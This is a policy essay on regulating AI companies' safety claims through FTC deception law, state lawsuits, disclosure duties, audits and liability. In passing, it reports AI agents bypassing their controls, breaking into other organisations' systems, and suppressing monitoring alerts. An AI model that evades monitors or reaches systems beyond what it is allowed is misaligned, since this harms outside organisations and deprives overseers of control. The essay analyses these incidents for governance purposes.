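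The FTC's draft policy on AI accuracy poses little threat to these lawsuits and laws, because a ban on false statements doesn't require anyone to deceive.

OpenAI might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an older federal law that protects websites from state-law claims over content that other people provide. ChatGPT generates its own answers, so the defence is doubtful even against claims over harmful conversations, and it hardly applies to OpenAI's own advertising.

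State judges will probably be the first to consider these arguments. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* notes that Florida sued only under state law and disclaimed any federal claim. A company normally cannot move such a case to federal court just because it plans to raise a federal defence. OpenAI could therefore have to argue preemption in eleven state court systems, and a single national answer is unlikely until one of the cases reaches the US Supreme Court.

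## The debate over whether regulators should police safety claims

Deception law works well against companies that mislead their customers about safety, but it does little about companies that describe a dangerous model honestly or say nothing about the danger. People who want regulators to police safety claims mostly worry about misleading companies. Many critics think the larger risk comes from companies that are honest or silent about dangerous models, or from the regulators themselves.

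### The case for policing

One reason to police safety promises is that they mean little if a company can break them without penalty. Amodei argues this although the FTC is investigating his own company, Anthropic. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," he wrote on 30 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic's history supports him. In February it dropped its commitment to pause, citing competition, and no regulator has penalised it.

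A company that breaks a promise already risks its reputation, though, and may lose staff and customers as a result. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has since resigned, joined Anthropic this year because of its safety reputation, according to the news site The State of AI.

The better reply is that punishing broken promises encourages companies to make vague ones. A careful lawyer will change "we will pause" to "we will consider pausing", a promise the company cannot break. That would be a loss, because definite commitments let outsiders hold a company to account. But customers who read the vaguer version would at least know how little the company had committed to.

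Buyers also cannot check most safety claims for themselves. Oregon recently became the twelfth state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, alleges that the company misled the public about ChatGPT's safety for children, according to Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*. A parent can read a few of a child's conversations but can't find out how often the chatbot tells other children what they want to hear.

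Experts can test products on buyers' behalf, but outsiders usually test only the released product. Child-safety groups have tested OpenAI's teen accounts and say that some of the safeguards are very easy to get around. Brinsa reports that two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them. Consumer testing would not have uncovered those incidents.

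The third argument is that Section 5 and its state equivalents already exist, so regulators need not wait for a new statute. Taylor and colleagues note that the state attorneys general who sued in October "did not wait for federal artificial intelligence rules". Waiting seemed futile at the time, but it looks less so since the November elections. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that large Democratic victories and public concern have made safety legislation more likely. The availability of existing law is a good reason to start now, but because that law has the gaps described earlier, including no FTC fine for most first offences, it is a weak reason to oppose a better statute.

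### Whether companies would publish less

AI companies publish a lot that the law does not require, and some of it is now used as evidence against them. Brinsa writes that when a regulator asks an outside evaluator for its files, "an evaluation stops being reassurance and becomes a record". In July Anthropic said it was talking with METR about an outside review of its incidents, in which METR would see all the transcripts. A cautious lawyer might now advise a company against offering such a review.

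Incident counts are especially easy to misread. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models bypassed their controls or tried to. Most are not known to have harmed anyone, many were failed attempts, and testers provoked some deliberately. A company that searches harder will find more incidents, so it may look worse than a careless rival that publishes nothing.

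Securities law offers the best evidence on whether lawsuits make companies quieter. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied 827 class actions in which investors accused companies of poor disclosure, and found that the companies told investors less after the lawsuits. But fear of a lawsuit can also make a company speak sooner. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, found that companies facing a sharp fall in earnings often announced it early, which he thought was partly to avoid being sued for staying silent.

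Experience with data security suggests that policing safety claims could also lead companies to stop writing things down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty people who work in the field. They found that lawyers often restrict what investigators write after a breach, and sometimes tell them to produce no final report, because the other side might obtain it in a lawsuit. The victim then learns less about how to prevent the next breach.

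Uber, which hid its 2016 breach from the FTC, is an extreme case. Its security chief, Joseph Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and have them sign non-disclosure agreements. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation. Although the FTC's attention gave Uber a stronger reason to hide the breach, the conviction gave other executives a reason to disclose breaches.

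So far, the FTC's investigation has not obviously discouraged AI companies from disclosing problems. After the agency confirmed it on 30 September, Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip and the visa applications, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. But two months is a short time, and outsiders cannot count the reports that companies decided not to write. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it a separate reason to disclose problems.

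The argument that enforcement discourages disclosure is weaker against deception cases than against unfairness cases. A deception case targets a misleading claim, and a company can protect itself by publishing unfavourable results alongside its claims. Staying silent does not keep internal records from the FTC, which can demand them. A company could avoid creating records by testing less, but then it would lack evidence for its safety claims. Disclosure does not protect a company in the same way in an unfairness case, because the disclosed incident is itself the alleged wrong. The FTC could reduce this problem by announcing that it will treat prompt, complete reports as a reason for leniency.

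### Technical expertise

Amodei wants government agencies or licensed independent organisations to test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, and for the risk that people lose control of them. The FTC, a consumer-protection agency, is not an obvious choice for that work. It set up an Office of Technology in 2023 to support its lawyers, but the companies it investigates employ many of the people who understand these models best.

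In its defence, the agency has never needed to be the leading expert on what it polices. It won *POM Wonderful* by relying on heart and urology specialists, and it checked IntelliVision's claims against tests run by a federal standards agency. Many AI cases would need even less science. If a company says it tested a model for hacking ability and its files contain no such test, a competent lawyer can prove the claim false.

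This defence is less convincing for risk ratings, because AI researchers have few settled standards. If the FTC picked one side, it could punish an honest scientific judgement, so it would be wiser to sue only companies that hide results or misdescribe their tests.

### Selective enforcement

Anthropic has made the most detailed public complaint that the government may single it out. In its share prospectus, it warned of selective enforcement and of worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff, Stanciuc reports. Curi wrote that the FTC's demands for testimony from Anthropic's executives appeared to confirm the warning.

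Anthropic has other reasons to worry. According to Emarat Al Youm, an Emirati newspaper summarising Axios, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift limits on using its technology for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In the summer, after talks about AI risks broke down, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that cut off customers' access to Anthropic's services for weeks. Trump's allies also criticise Amodei as a leading "doomer", someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.

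The government replies that Anthropic earned some of this attention. Officials complained that the company was not open enough and reported incidents late. Anthropic's slow report of the false murder tip gives their complaint some support. The FTC has also sent demands to OpenAI and to people at other AI companies. None of this proves that the agency chose its targets fairly, but it makes the FTC's treatment of Anthropic look less unusual than the company's other disputes with Washington.

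A company would not necessarily help its case in court by proving that the FTC had unfairly singled it out. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the Supreme Court let the agency order one car-parts company to stop a pricing practice even though its competitors were allegedly doing the same. Courts will interfere only if the FTC has clearly abused its discretion, or if the company can prove something more, such as retaliation for its speech.

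Favouritism is even harder to challenge. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If the White House told the FTC to spare a company whose owner had supported the President, the company's competitors could not force the agency to sue. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, commissioners have no job protection that would make it easier for them to refuse such an instruction.

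State attorneys general, who do not answer to the President, are the main check on this. But most are elected and may also prefer targets that voters recognise. The company with the best-known chatbot has so far faced twelve state suits.

### Harm to people who bought nothing

In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the Wharton professor David Hsu described the dangers listed in Anthropic's prospectus as "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences". Many Americans seem to see AI similarly. In a recent poll reported by CBS News, eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, which consumer law was not written to do.

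Accurate safety claims do not prevent harm when most of the risk falls on people other than the buyer. A company could truthfully say on its sales page that its model is excellent at programming and could also help a skilled person make a dangerous virus. The company would have deceived nobody, but a programmer might still buy the model because he gets all of the help with his code and bears only a tiny share of the risk of an epidemic.

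Supporters of the FTC can reply that its power over unfair practices also protects people who are not customers, as in the *Neovi* case about forged cheques. That power is easier to use after an identifiable injury than against a danger that may never materialise. Supporters can also argue that truthful statements help people other than buyers, because journalists and legislators are more likely to notice a model's dangers if its maker cannot call it safe. This is a good reason to punish false assurances, though the benefit depends on somebody else acting on the truth.

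### Whether companies exaggerate the danger

The opposite complaint is that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their models. Critics suggest that companies do this to advertise their products as powerful and to persuade governments to adopt rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Ferguson has expressed similar doubts about companies that want both safety rules and an antitrust exemption. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review, said the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That is only partly right, since leaders of OpenAI,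 Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for limits on the same day. Their agreement does not refute Sacks, though, because all four companies are large and could afford to comply.

Some of Amodei's proposals would suit Anthropic and one could hurt it badly, which matters for judging the capture argument. Compulsory audits would burden a start-up more than Anthropic, unless the law covered only the most capable models. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses its newest model to develop the next would probably hurt the leading companies most, because it would give others time to catch up. He also supported three bills that would tighten export restrictions on advanced US technology such as AI chips, which would help American companies against Chinese ones.

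The State of AI argues that danger warnings have long helped Anthropic distinguish itself from competitors, but that the same warnings mean more in a prospectus because the company can be liable for what it tells investors. A prospectus is a weaker test of sincerity than this suggests, because a long list of risks protects a company from investors' lawsuits, so the company has little to lose by exaggerating a danger there.

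Costly actions are better evidence than warnings. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model, the most expensive stage of building it, until at least January. CEO Dario Amodei calls the delay of six weeks or more very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says that no incident caused it and that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to work such as security and monitoring.

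A sceptic can point out that Amodei acknowledges, in the notes to his essay, that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. The announcement did not obviously hurt the company either, since its shares rose more than 10% that day, although they were recovering from a fall the week before. Still, a delay of the main product is hard to explain as a marketing trick, and a company can profit from a warning it believes. The summer's incidents also show that some of the dangers were real, even if forecasts of human extinction are a separate matter.

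### Whether a warning can be deceptive

A warning can break Section 5 if a company uses it to sell something. The FTC brought such a case in 2019 against Office Depot and its supplier Support.com. The stores offered customers a free computer check, and the FTC alleged that the software reported signs of malware whenever customers said yes to simple questions about symptoms, regardless of what was on the machine. Staff then sold them repairs. The allegedly false warning was material because frightened customers paid for those repairs. The companies paid $35 million to settle.

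An AI company could similarly tell banks that its newest model can break into most banking systems and offer them a defensive service built on that model. If the company's own tests showed that the model failed against ordinary security, the warning would be a false claim about both the threat and the product, and ordinary deception law would cover it.

A claim that a model is "too dangerous to release" is harder to judge. It implies unusual ability when it appears on a page selling a restricted version of the model, and the company should be able to support that implication with tests. The same claim is much less like advertising in a research paper that isn't selling a product.

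A warning can also mislead by making a danger sound hypothetical when it has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a claim that Alphabet, Google's parent, misled them by warning in general terms about security problems when it already knew of one. The same logic would apply to an AI company that told business customers its agents "could" reach other companies' systems when they had already done so. Anthropic avoided this problem with investors by disclosing its breakouts as well as the general risk.

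The law treats warnings addressed to Congress differently. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court considered a publicity campaign in which railways had secretly sponsored attacks on lorry companies to win favourable laws. The Court held that antitrust law did not forbid a campaign to influence legislation, even a deceptive one, and courts have since applied the principle outside antitrust. Because of this principle and the First Amendment's protection of non-commercial speech, the FTC would almost certainly lose a case accusing Amodei of exaggerating extinction risk in an essay about legislation, and it would be left to critics and legislators to answer any exaggeration.

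### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in November

Amodei asked Congress for much more than truthful advertising. Under his plan, companies would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. They would have to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test and audit the models, and the government could block the training or release of any model that was too dangerous. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.

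OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay a few hours later. They argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control, The Business Times reports. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's leaders also said companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. That would reverse the usual position under the FTC Act, where a company may act until the agency shows that it broke the law.

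Their proposals would cover decisions that companies make before they have customers, which deception law barely covers. The proposals would not replace that law, because a company can still advertise an approved model dishonestly. The companies may also be more comfortable asking for rules that also bind their rivals than accepting lawsuits that affect only themselves. OpenAI made the same complaint when it told the October states that it wanted industry-wide policies.

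### Comparing the alternatives

The differences are clearest in four cases: a false safety claim in an advertisement, a dangerous model that its maker never called safe, an escaped agent that damages another company, and a near miss that nobody outside the company has heard about.

| Approach | False advertisement | Dangerous model, no claim | Damage to an outsider | Hidden near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
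| FTC deception case | Yes | No | Only if it contradicts a claim | Only if it contradicts a claim |
| Industry self-regulation | Often | Only if companies agree to act | Rarely compensates the victim | Unlikely |
| Duty of truthful disclosure | Only on the subjects the law covers | Only if the law requires a risk report | Only if the law requires an incident report | Only if the law requires an incident report |
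| Protection for good-faith reports | No | Sometimes, through staff reports | Faster warning, no compensation | Yes, if people use it |
| Liability for harm | Only if someone suffers a loss | Only after harm | Yes | No |
| Mandatory audits | Only if auditors check marketing | Yes, if the tests are good | May prevent it | Often |

Self-regulation is the quickest option to set up, and it can work well for advertising. The National Advertising Division can refer a company that ignores its decisions to the FTC, so its influence depends partly on a regulator with legal powers. The White House accord has no such backing. Anthropic writes and publishes its own account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, and the version dated 23 July came a week before it disclosed the three break-ins. Even an honest company can omit problems from such an account because it has not yet found them.

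A law requiring companies' disclosures to be truthful, such as SB 53, covers documents that may not count as advertising. It works best alongside a duty to report, because a ban on false statements alone gives companies a reason to say nothing. Oregon is asking a court to impose a similar duty on OpenAI alone by ordering it to adequately disclose the harms its products pose to children. A legislature could define "adequately" and apply the requirement to every chatbot, which would be fairer and easier to enforce.

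Aviation has a long record of protecting people who report mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, does not use the reports to punish people, except over accidents and crimes. It generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The reports allow NASA to warn the whole industry about a hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, before it causes a crash.

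An AI version would need narrower protection, because the reporter would often be a powerful company rather than a pilot who fears losing a licence. The law could bar regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the incident from other records. It should not excuse a company that already knew about the fault and did nothing. OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack would probably not be protected, whereas an engineer's prompt report in May might have brought help in time. This would address the fear of disclosure much better than asking the FTC to be lenient.

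Liability compensates victims, which audits cannot do, and gives companies a reason to prevent harm without telling them how. But the threat of lawsuits deters too little when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, as Shavell (1984) explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale. If one of its models contributed to an epidemic that cost $1 trillion, the entire sum would cover about 8% of the damage. Liability is therefore much better suited to harms like the Hugging Face attack than to the disasters that AI executives warn about.

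Mandatory audits are the only approach in the table designed to find a dangerous model before anyone makes a claim about it or suffers harm. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in July might have asked why the monitors were not running on its hacking tests. But auditors can miss problems, as Facebook's privacy assessor did, and auditors paid by the company they inspect have a reason not to look too hard. Inspectors also need authority to act on what they find. Federal Reserve supervisors identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time. Amodei's proposal to let the government halt a model's training or release addresses that failure, but it would also give a politically controlled agency far more power over AI companies than the FTC has now.
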